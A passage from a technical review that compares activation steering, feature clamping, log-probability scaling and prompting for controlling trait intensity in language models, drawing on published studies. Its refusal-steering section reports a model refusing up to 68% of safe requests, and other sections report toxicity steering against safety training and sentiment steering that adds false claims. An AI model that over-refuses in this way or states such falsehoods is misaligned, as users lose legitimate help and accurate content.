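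Lowering the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, also helped, as did a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once, across four layers, was only marginally better than steering one. Even with these refinements, the steered model did worse than the model given a system prompt. The system prompt had one advantage, because it told the model exactly what the judge was looking for. The experimenters also thought the prompted model mentioned the tower as if to meet a requirement. Someone who wants an occasional, natural reference might not be happy with either version.

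### Small steps, large changes

Other features of Llama 3.1 8B are just as sensitive. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used a public set of autoencoders to test whether Anthropic's results carry over to this model, and some did. A coefficient of 2 on a coffee feature changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and −2 removed coffee from a sentence about a Brazilian crop.

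With another feature, for the health effects of coffee, the model named coffee at a coefficient of 5. At 6 it named "a simple cup of hot tea" first and then coffee, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis at 2. Some features had no effect until the coefficient reached 10 or more.

Ronge and colleagues conclude that steering is too fragile for uses where safety depends on it. Their examples support caution but don't measure how often such failures happen. They generated one 70-token continuation per setting, with a fixed random seed. The jump to soccer could be chance, because a tiny change in the probabilities can make the program pick a different word. Repeating each setting with fifty different seeds would show whether tennis becomes steadily more likely between 0 and 2.

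The other finding is harder to attribute to chance. A feature labelled "references to coffee" in fact responded to the letters "coff", and steering it with a coefficient of −20 stopped the model from writing "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. A language model had written the label after reading texts that activated the feature. A designer could easily pick a feature labelled "formal language" that mostly responds to "Dear" or "Sir", and would not be able to tell from the label alone.

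Ronge and colleagues also use "clamping" to mean something else. Their main text describes adding a multiple of the feature's existing output, which would have no effect on a token where the feature is inactive. Their appendix instead describes ordinary adding, where the coefficient multiplies the feature's vector, and this fits the results better. Anyone reusing a published coefficient should check the formula or the code to see which method it belongs to.

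### What high settings cost

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed the bridge demonstration with a more systematic test of 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias, political views and neutrality. It measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, at nine steering factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy held up between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and dropped sharply outside that range. If the factor is a multiple of the feature's maximum, as in the earlier paper, then the bridge feature at 10 was well outside this range.

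Ronge and colleagues object that a feature with no effect would also pass this test. That is a fair criticism of the accuracy curves, but the study separately measured effects between −5 and 5, and some were large. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%.

Several features also changed answers outside their topics. A feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9%. Anthropic explains that the researchers picked features by the texts that activate them, which may not match how the features affect the output.

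Sample outputs in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) show a feature going from mild influence to obsession. The model was asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". With the gender-bias feature at 0, it offered several endings, using both "he" and "she". At 5, it gave one ending with "she" and commented that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it ignored the request and discussed the number of men in elementary teaching.

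The appendix also has a small comparison with prompts. The researchers wrote five prompts for each of two political topics, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly opposed, and measured the share of answers on the opposing side.

| Position in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| Generally in favour | 12.8% | 4.3% |
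| Mixed or balanced | 46.5% | 24.2% |
| Generally opposed, or cautious | 83.0% | 51.9% |
| Strongly opposed | 68.1% | 55.2% |

Most of the change happens in the two middle steps. On abortion, the "strongly" opposed prompt had an effect 15 percentage points weaker than the "generally" opposed one. The prompts differ in the arguments they mention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adverb. Prompts on one topic changed answers on the other too. Durmus and colleagues conclude that neither method is clearly better.

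O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the side effects of clamping more directly. They wanted Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini to refuse harmful requests more often. They asked it for a manual on making a petrol bomb, listed the features that were active in its refusal, and tested which of them increased refusals when clamped at 12. The table shows the results for the best feature, with a system prompt about safety for comparison. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

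| Setting | Refuses unsafe requests | Refuses safe requests | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 improves results on unsafe requests by 5 percentage points, but worsens them by 28 points on safe requests and by 23 on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. The researchers found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusing to answer didn't cause the accuracy loss. Instead, the model chose option C far more often than any other.

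A model with a very strong tendency to refuse would still know school maths, so the feature's vector must also affect something besides refusal. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether safety features are a special case by clamping a feature for Western philosophy. The model brought up philosophy in answer to unrelated questions, and accuracy could fall further than with the refusal feature. One answer credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off when a refusal feature was clamped at 2.5. Refusals of unsafe requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. The Phi-3 autoencoder had only 24,576 features, and a larger one might have separated refusal more cleanly.

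### Telling obsession from a strong trait

A model with a strong trait still does what the user asked, while an obsessed model replaces the task with the concept. If a user asks to reschedule a meeting, a very formal assistant does it in very formal language, but an obsessed one might lecture the user on correct forms of address. The difference is obvious when the concept is a topic such as a bridge but easier to miss when it is a style, because a judge that looks for signs of formality may give the lecture a high score.

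The most direct check is to test prompts that have nothing to do with the concept. In one test by Ronge and colleagues, a feature for lists turned an explanation of photosynthesis into a labelled list. The text was strongly styled but still an explanation, though it used the word "list" twice, a small sign that the steering was adding the concept as well as the style. For a formality control, the designer could ask for a packing list or a short piece of code at each setting and count mentions of etiquette, letters or titles. A setting is too high if the count exceeds the unsteered model's, even if the emails still look good.

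The Eiffel Tower experiment measured repetition as the share of three-token sequences in an answer that had already occurred in it. In short answers, a share above 0.2 usually meant a visible repetition problem. The average was 0.27 even at the coefficient with the best combined score.

Identity claims may appear at lower coefficients than the other signs. At a coefficient of 8, "Who are you?" brought up the Eiffel Tower, while the business prompt showed no clear effect. An open question about the model itself contains little that competes with the steered concept. This evidence comes from two prompts and one feature, but adding an identity question to a sweep takes almost no extra work.

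Some damage doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clamped Phi-3 Mini's preference for option C appeared only in a multiple-choice test, so it is worth running a few dozen such questions at each setting. Another warning sign is an answer about a related subject instead of the one in the question, like the reply about teachers to a question about a nurse.

### Keeping the activation within its usual range

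An obvious remedy is to limit how high the feature can go. *Activation capping* leaves a token alone while the feature's activation is below a limit τ, and otherwise lowers it to τ:

x ← x − max(fᵢ − τ, 0)wᵢ

The limit can be set from the feature's activations on ordinary text that shows the trait, for example at the value that only 5% of them exceed. In the invented bridge example, adding 2 gave activations of 2, 3 and 7. A cap of 5 changes these to 2, 3 and 5, so the real mention of the bridge keeps its ordinary value and the other two words are still raised by 2.

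A cap works well for a trait that the model shows too much of by itself. To stop an assistant from becoming more flattering over a long conversation, a designer could cap a flattery feature without adding anything, and most replies would be unaffected. A cap is less useful for producing a trait that the model doesn't show. The Eiffel Tower feature's highest ordinary activation was 4.77, but the best steering coefficient was about twice that, so a cap at 4.77 would have prevented the gibberish and probably most mentions of the tower too.

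The reverse rule, which *AxBench* tested, sets a floor by raising activations below the target and leaving the rest unchanged. In the invented example, a floor of 2 would give 2, 2 and 5. This keeps a low clamp from weakening real mentions, but it scored about the same as ordinary clamping in the benchmark. Herbster and colleagues used a similar rule to move tokens with a low honesty score up to a fixed target. A floor still puts the concept on every token, so by itself it does not reduce obsession.

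Anthropic lists other options that its 29-feature study did not test. It says adding a constant can create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. One alternative is to multiply the activation. Multiplying by 1.5 would turn activations of 0, 1 and 5 into 0, 1.5 and 7.5, so the bridge would become more prominent only where the text already involves it. But a feature at 0 stays at 0, so multiplying can't introduce a trait that is absent. Another option is to change a feature only when some other feature is active, such as steering formality only while the model is writing an email.

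O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar condition for refusal. A separate classifier would check each request, and the system would steer only when the classifier's confidence is low, so safe requests would avoid most of the damage. Anthropic also suggests steering only the reply, because its method steered the user's question as well.

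## Words and coefficients compared on the same tasks

Most of the prompts and vectors described so far were tested on different models, with different judges and requests, so their results don't show which method controls trait strength better. A direct comparison uses the same model, requests and judge for both. It also needs similar effort on each, because either method can beat the other if it is tuned more carefully.

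### Ten levels of five traits

In June 2024, Zhou and colleagues compared the two controls on ten levels of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. They measured conciseness by word count and the other traits by Elo rating.

The prompts used 20 phrases per trait, running from one extreme to the other. The anger phrases start at "serenely peaceful" and end at "utterly livid, maximum anger". The formality phrases run from "extremely disrespectful" through "casual" and "very formal" to "regal", "divine" and "transcendent". The steering used a similar set of strengths and relied on representation engineering, which finds a trait's direction from a model's activations on prompts that evoke the trait.

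For every model and trait, they tested the 20 candidates on a separate set of questions and kept the best sequence of ten. To score a sequence, they added its calibration error to its standard deviation across questions, then divided the sum by the width of the scale times the relevance of the replies. Both controls therefore had ten settings chosen from 20 by the same rule, which makes this comparison much fairer than most later ones.

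Three models have results for both controls. Each cell gives the calibration error for prompting, then for steering.

| Trait | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.87 / 1.94 | 0.63 / 1.33 | 0.72 / 1.32 |
| Happiness | 1.07 / 1.18 | 0.42 / 1.52 | 0.32 / 1.68 |
| Formality | 1.33 / 1.86 | 1.08 / 2.06 | 1.24 / 1.90 |
| Understandability | 3.70 / 2.08 | 1.55 / 2.29 | 1.63 / 0.58 |
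| Conciseness | 1.30 / 1.26 | 1.11 / 1.40 | 1.30 / 1.39 |

The paper gives no unit for these errors. They are probably steps on the ten-level scale, since they can't be Elo points when the anger scale spans more than 1,200 of those. If they are steps, a control that always produced the middle intensity would have an error of 2.5. Steering for formality on Llama 2 7B has an error of 2.06, which is not much better.

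Prompting had lower error than steering in 12 of the 15 cells. Steering had lower error in the other three, though by only 0.04 for conciseness on Mistral. For understandability on Llama 2 13B, steering was far more accurate, but only 72% of its replies were relevant, against 91% for prompting. For understandability on Mistral, steering had both lower error and more relevant replies, mainly because the prompts did worse than a control fixed at the middle of the scale.

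Steering's one clear advantage was its consistency on conciseness. The standard deviation across questions was 0.76 to 0.92 for steering and 2.68 to 3.62 for prompting. The prompt template may explain some of this difference. It asked for a three-sentence reply, which conflicts with "extremely redundant" or "terse", and the models may have resolved the conflict differently from one question to the next. On the other four traits, prompting was more consistent in 11 of 12 cells.

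### Why the adverb list failed

Zhou and colleagues also tested phrases like those a designer might write in five minutes. They had GPT-4 suggest adverbs of degree and used the ten most frequent for every trait: "extremely not", "very not", "moderately not", "somewhat not", "a little bit not", "a little bit", "somewhat", "moderately", "very" and "extremely". In a third test, they chose each model's phrases using only the results from the other models. The table shows the calibration errors for GPT-4.

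| Trait | Phrases chosen for GPT-4 | Phrases chosen for other models | Fixed adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Understandability | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 | 1.63 | 7.17 |

The fixed adverbs roughly doubled the error on anger and multiplied it by nine on conciseness, to 7.17. Even the worst possible replies within the ten levels would average an error of 7.0, so some of GPT-4's replies must have been far longer or shorter than the scale allowed for. The standard deviations changed much less than the errors did, so the adverbs gave fairly repeatable intensities that missed their targets.

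Phrases borrowed from other models usually beat the adverbs, but they gave higher error than phrases chosen for the model itself in 26 of 30 cases, across six models and five traits. For formality level 3, GPT-4 did best with "highly inappropriate" and Llama 2 70B with "neutral". Zhou and colleagues add that the best phrases may not even have the same order across models. Sorting phrases by how strong they sound is therefore guesswork, and a list that works on one model needs testing on the next.

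The paper contains mistakes that make the individual cells of its table more useful than its summary of the trend. It gives the number of questions per trait as 300 in one place and 500 in another, though only 300 fits its total of 1,500. It also says that larger models may do worse, but cites as evidence a steady fall in error as Llama 2 grows from 7 to 70 billion parameters, which would be an improvement. The table shows no steady fall for any trait, and for anger the error rises from 0.63 to 0.72 to 1.50.

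The models date from 2023, and the researchers report no search for the best layer to steer. The result is decent evidence that selected phrases beat a basic steering vector on small models of that period, but weaker evidence about vectors made with later methods.

### A slider that scales the prompt's effect

In their 2026 slider study, Zhang and colleagues compared a numbered prompt with a third kind of control. *Log-probability scaling* runs the model with and without a phrase such as "in a formal tone", measures how much the phrase changes the log-probability of each possible next token, and multiplies that change by a number λ:

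log p_λ(x) = log p(x | no phrase) + λ [log p(x | phrase) − log p(x | no phrase)]

The results then need rescaling to add up to 1. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 the model behaves as if the user had written it. A λ above 1 exaggerates the phrase's effect, and a negative λ pushes the model away from it.

Suppose the first word of the rescheduling email can only be "Does" or "Would". Adding the phrase lowers the model's probability of picking "Does" from 80% to 40% and raises its probability of picking "Would" from 20% to 60%.

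| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Would" | 20% | 38% | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| "Does" | 80% | 62% | 40% | 10% | 2% |

Log-probability scaling changes no activations, so it isn't activation steering. But its formula has the same form as the one from the simplified theory of steering, with the phrase's effect on each token in place of M, so it should saturate for the same reason. Unlike a steering vector, which adds the same push at every position, log-probability scaling recalculates the phrase's effect at each position from the text written so far.

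It also needs no training examples, so a user can turn any phrase into a slider. But it takes more computation, because with n sliders the model has to run n + 2 times for every token, although it can do this in one batch.

Zhang and colleagues compared log-probability scaling with a numbered prompt, which put an instruction such as "formality: 2/7" before the request. Qwen3-8B wrote at seven levels of 35 style traits, set one, two or three at a time, and a judge model scored the intensity of each trait from 1 to 7. The average slope of judged intensity against requested level (ideally 1) was 0.61 for log-probability scaling and 0.32 for the numbered prompt. In the appendix, which pools the scores across traits, the slopes are 0.58 and 0.31.

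| Traits set at once | Slope, numbered prompt | Slope, log-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The numbered prompt got weaker with each added trait, much as the personality prompts did when used to set five traits at once. Scaling stayed effective with two traits but became much less effective with more.

The appendix gives two counts of the traits on which scaling had a steeper slope than the numbered prompt, 29 of 35 and 30 of 35. It names five exceptions, which fits 30. Four of the five are kinds of warmth: agreeable, friendly, generous and warm. The numbered prompt's slopes on these four were only 0.31 to 0.40, but scaling's were lower still, and its slope for "generous" was −0.08. Perhaps Qwen is so friendly by default that adding the phrase barely changes its probabilities, which leaves little to multiply. Scaling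 raised the slope most on traits that the numbered prompt hardly moved, such as "tense", where the slope rose from 0.10 to 0.99.

### A steeper slope can hide a switch

Zhang and colleagues describe their control as stronger and better calibrated. The figures support "stronger" better than "better calibrated". In the test, levels 1 to 7 corresponded to values of λ from −10 to 10, so each step was 3.33:

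| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | −10 | −6.67 | −3.33 | 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 10 |

The effect grew until λ was about 3.33, which is level 5, the first step above the unmodified model. Levels 6 and 7 did not increase it further.

A control like this can have a slope closer to the ideal of 1 than an even control does. Suppose a switch produces scores of 2, 2, 2, 4, 6, 6 and 6 at the seven levels, and an even control rises in equal steps from 2 to 6. Their ranges are the same, but the slope is 0.86 for the switch and 0.67 for the even control, although the switch is plainly the worse control. The study reports how close the slopes are to 1, which doesn't rule out this problem. Reporting the calibration error at each level would rule it out.

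The finished slider uses a narrower range, from λ = 0 to λ = 3 in steps of 0.5. This was a sensible response to the saturation, but all seven positions lie between levels 4 and 5 of the test, so the test doesn't measure how evenly they are spaced. The examples in the appendix are encouraging. In one, an announcement of a campus event goes from plain at 0 to an exclamation mark at 1, "Get ready to make a difference" at 2 and a call to "celebrate, connect" at 3. But two examples can't establish an even scale, and anyone building this slider would need a sweep between 0 and 3 to check it.

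The numbered prompt was also a weak baseline. It didn't describe what 1 and 7 sound like, and nobody tuned its wording for Qwen3-8B. A prompt asking for formality 1 out of 7 may produce neutral text, while λ = −10 pushes the model away from formal words. The judge scored only intensity, so the comparison doesn't show whether the text at λ = 10 was still good.

In a user study, twelve people tried to match target texts, such as a formal and apologetic email to a client, with the sliders and with an ordinary chat interface running the same model. Their texts met an average of 3.61 of 4 target preferences with the sliders and 3.31 with chat. The sliders came with toggles, menus and highlighting, so the gain can't be attributed to log-probability scaling alone. Sliders were also the most used widget, making up 52% of those people created.

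### Summaries with a chosen sentiment

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025; Findings of EACL 2026) compared steering, prompting and both together on a practical task. Thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarised chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers, and the researchers tried to control the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. They built the steering vectors in the usual way, mostly from 100 contrasting pairs of texts.

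The prompts asked, for example, for a summary "emphasizing positive outcomes" or one in "simple and easy to understand language". There was one prompt for each direction and one neutral prompt, and none used words like "slightly" or "very". The table shows results for both methods with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on news stories. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and the last column gives the estimated US school grade needed to read the text.

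| Control | Sentiment | Grade level |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at −2 | −0.55 | 14.3 |
| Steering at −1 | −0.30 | 13.7 |
| Prompt for negative or complex text | −0.30 | 15.2 |
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 | 12.6 |
| Prompt for positive or simple text | 0.27 | 10.4 |
| Steering at 1 | 0.20 | 10.2 |
| Steering at 2 | 0.79 | 11.1 |

Average sentiment rose fairly evenly between coefficients of −2 and 1, by 0.22 to 0.28 per step, and then by 0.59 in the last step, from 1 to 2. The sentiment of individual summaries varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 at most settings, so two neighbouring settings often produced the same sentiment on a given article. At a coefficient of 2, the standard deviation fell to 0.1 because nearly every summary was strongly positive.

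Steering worked less well for readability. A steering coefficient of 1 lowered the grade level about as much as the prompt did, but a coefficient of 2 raised it again. When the goal was more complex text, the prompt raised the grade level more than either negative coefficient did. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering generally gives stronger control than prompting in small models and that the two are on par in larger ones, because prompting improves more with scale. In the abstract, they say only that prompting offers weaker control, so the body of the paper is the better guide for anyone using a large model.

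### What a stronger setting costs

Prompting had a negligible effect on the quality of the summaries, while steering harmed quality more as the coefficient moved further from zero. To check their automatic measures, Braun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries at each of eleven readability-steering coefficients. The ratings for eight of those coefficients, on a scale from 0 to 1, are below.

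| Coefficient | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Fluency | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The summaries stay fluent and accurate at coefficients between −1 and 1. Almost all of the useful range is below 0, because the model's ordinary summaries are already fairly simple and simplicity reaches its maximum at 0.5. A slider with evenly spaced coefficients from −1 to 1 would change the text a lot in its lower half and very little in its upper half.

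Sentiment steering introduced false claims that readers could easily miss. One article reported that the airline Finnair was criticized after wrongly claiming that it didn't fly over Ukraine. With a sentiment coefficient of 1.5, Llama 3.2 1B's summary said the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Braun and colleagues found that sentiment steering caused more of these false claims than readability steering, and that larger models stayed accurate at higher strengths than smaller ones. At still higher strengths, models repeated words linked to the trait.

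Steering is limited when it pushes against safety training, as it does with toxicity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the toxicity vector had no real effect until a coefficient of about 2, and by then text quality had collapsed. This fits the earlier results on refusal and evil personas.

### Comparisons at a single setting

Many of the best-known comparisons don't test levels of intensity. *AxBench*, a large benchmark from 2025, measures whether a method can get a concept into a reply while the reply still answers the question. It uses 500 concepts, taken from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, for each of four model layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Its score combines ratings from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the Eiffel Tower experiment borrowed this scoring.

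For each concept, the researchers sampled ten instructions and generated replies at several steering strengths. They used half of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other half to test it. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, which retrains the model. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features did worse than steering with a plain difference of averages. The benchmark's own method, ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples, was the only steering method that came near prompting and fine-tuning.

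The design picks the best strength for each steering method, so the vectors didn't lose because they were turned up too far. But it picks that strength using only five instructions, and noise in the choice hurts steering but not prompting. A larger limitation for evaluating intensity control is that the benchmark rewards full expression of the concept. A method that correctly produced a faint trace of formality would score 1 out of 2 for the concept and look worse than one that overdid it.

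*Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* (2026) uses concept ratings in the style of *AxBench* on two layers of Gemma 2 9B, with material from several Stack Exchange forums. This reply challenges the ranking of sparse autoencoders, since badly chosen or badly labelled features may have lowered it. It doesn't test whether their steering strengths form an even scale. For their sample outputs, the researchers picked strengths that gave a visible effect.

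Goodfire, an interpretability company, sold a tool called Auto Steer that was meant to choose features for the user. The user typed a goal such as "be funny", and the tool generated examples with and without the behaviour, found the features that distinguished the two sets and chose how strongly to set each one. In January 2025, a week-long independent test compared Auto Steer with adding the same goal to the end of the prompt. It used ten goals, with 30 prompts each, on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

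Adding the goal to the prompt generally matched or beat Auto Steer on the behaviour and left coherence intact, while Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. When the goal was creativity, one story about a magical forest turned into a stream of words that kept repeating "ideas". On the 70-billion-parameter model, having a language model pick three features from a list worked better than Auto Steer, so some of Auto Steer's shortfall came from its choice of features. Combining the prompt with Auto Steer produced the strongest behaviour but still reduced coherence. The test was small and used a single judge model, and later versions of Auto Steer may have done better.

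*What Can We Actually Steer?* found that whether prompting or steering scores higher depends on the behaviour. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting scored slightly lower than steering for personality traits (87.9 against 90.8) but far higher for public figures (89.1 against 51.4). The steered answers were much less coherent, so steering's three-point lead on personality traits is not a good reason to choose it.

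### Why the verdicts differ

The comparisons disagree partly because they measure different things. A designer who needs five levels of formality needs to know how the middle levels behave, but *AxBench* and the Auto Steer test didn't measure any middle levels. The summarisation study varied the coefficient but not the prompt. Of the studies above, only the one by Zhou and colleagues tested both words and a steering vector at a full set of levels and tuned each one.

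*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tests requests about personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Prompting scored about the same at every level. Steering matched or beat it on the broadest requests, but fell further behind as requests got more specific. "Be more cheerful" is a broad request, while many *AxBench* concepts are narrow, and the researchers suggest that this helps explain why prompting did so well there. Formality and sentiment are broad traits, so steering may work better on them than it does on narrow concepts. However, the three levels vary detail, not intensity, so a vector that works well on a broad trait may still have no coefficient that produces a slight change.

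Whether steering or prompting works better can depend on how the prompt is worded. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 70B prompted with the fixed adverbs had errors between 1.84 and 3.07, while steered Llama 2 13B had errors between 0.58 and 1.90, lower on all five traits. The models differ in size, so this is only suggestive, but the steering vectors that did worse than selected phrases would probably have done better than an untested list of adverbs. Zhang and colleagues' numbered prompt is closer to the adverb list than to the selected phrases, so their result shows that scaling works better than a number typed into a prompt, but not whether it works better than a good prompt.

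The quality of the vector matters just as much. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, a vector trained directly for steering consistently beat a plain difference of averages, though it still trailed prompting overall. *Steer Like the LLM* measures the push that a prompt asking for the trait applies at each token, by subtracting the model's normal activations from its activations under that prompt. This push varies along the reply, whereas an ordinary steering vector applies the same push to every token, including "Dear", the date of the meeting and the full stop. A constant push strong enough to change the wording may be too strong for tokens where the trait should have no influence. The paper trains small models to imitate the prompt's varying push, using only cases where the prompt worked.

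Zhu and Zhu write that prompts have a related advantage because the instruction stays in the context, where later tokens can draw on it when relevant. They conclude from earlier comparisons that prompting is still a strong baseline and can balance control and quality better, especially when the aim is to insert a concept.

Prompting probably gains more than steering as models get larger. Braun and colleagues found that both methods improved with scale, but prompting improved more. Nearly all the comparisons above used models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, because researchers can steer only models whose weights they have. None shows how steering would compare with a well-tuned prompt on the strongest commercial models of 2026.

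Finally, the choice of units can change the result of a comparison. Zhang and colleagues could have mapped the seven levels to values of λ from −3 to 3, and the same method would have given a different slope. A numbered prompt doesn't allow this choice, since 7 out of 7 is the top. To compare two controls fairly, a tester should first invert each response curve, as described for steering coefficients, and then compare the errors on new prompts. Otherwise the result depends partly on how well the end points were chosen.

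A third approach is to train a model for the task, which can beat both. *SENSESHIFT* trains models of 149 and 395 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to fill in a missing sentence after a marker giving its sentiment as a number, such as 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper reports better control than prompting, steering and much larger models trained on instructions. The comparison somewhat favored the trained models, because a word-based sentiment tool called VADER both labeled their training data and scored the results. They had learned VADER's scale, while the prompted models had to infer it. The paper acknowledges this for prompting. In a blind comparison with the closest competitor, a 2-billion-parameter model that had the same markers, eight people also preferred the small model's match to the requested sentiment. Training is a reasonable choice for a product with one important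 slider and plenty of data, but less so for one that lets users invent their own sliders.

### Using a prompt and a small coefficient together

A prompt can set the rough level of a trait, and a small steering coefficient can adjust it. Braun and colleagues found that combining the two gave the strongest control in their study. In Gemma 3 12B, the combination moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction with a coefficient of 0.5, while steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 to do the same. When the coefficient is small, the damage from steering rises roughly with its square. A coefficient of 0.5 could therefore do about a ninth of the damage of 1.5, though 1.5 may be too large for that rule to hold.

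At the same coefficient, the combination harmed quality more than steering alone, but it also produced much more of the trait, so a fair test compares quality at equal sentiment. On that basis Braun and colleagues judge the combination the best option at moderate strengths, and their sentiment results support this. For topic, they found a clear loss of quality once the coefficient went above 1 or below −1.

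However, their combination of prompting and steering doesn't yet give gradual control. They used the encouraging prompt at every positive coefficient, the discouraging prompt at every negative one and the neutral prompt at 0. Moving the coefficient from 0 to 0.5 therefore replaced the neutral prompt with the encouraging one. Most of the change in sentiment came in this step, and further steering added little. A user adjusting the coefficient would notice a jump on either side of 0.

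The jump disappears if each level has its own prompt and the coefficient only corrects that prompt's error. In the earlier example, the five verbal formality levels had invented scores of 1.3, 1.4, 3.0, 4.5 and 4.6. Level 2 should score 2.0 and level 4 should score 4.0, so the designer keeps the wording and steers each of these prompts with a few small relative strengths.

| Prompt | Strength | Score | Strength | Score | Strength chosen |
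|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| Level 4 | −0.05 | 4.2 | −0.10 | 3.7 | −0.07 |

The last column comes from the same interpolation that inverts a full sweep, which has to be done separately for each prompt because a prompt moves the model to a different point on its response curve. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of prompt examples and steering add up on the log-odds scale, which is a reason to expect the correction to work. The same finding implies that it will fail at the flat top of the curve. If "extremely formal" has already pushed the text there, a small positive coefficient will add almost nothing, and a negative one may be needed to get any difference between levels 4 and 5.

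Log-probability scaling can do the same without a steering vector. A designer could write a good phrase for level 4 and set λ to 0.8 if the result is a little too formal, or to 1.2 if it isn't formal enough. Both values are close to 1, where the model just follows the prompt, so the text should stay fluent. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such small corrections, and each slider still requires extra runs of the model.

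None of these comparisons included a prompt chosen for each level with a small steering correction added, scored email by email. A test would compare the tuned prompts alone, the tuned coefficients alone and the two together on new requests, and report the calibration error and the spread at each level. The spread matters most, because a single coefficient moves every email at that level in the same direction. It can raise an average from 1.4 to 2.0, but it can't be relied on to bring casual and stiff emails closer together.
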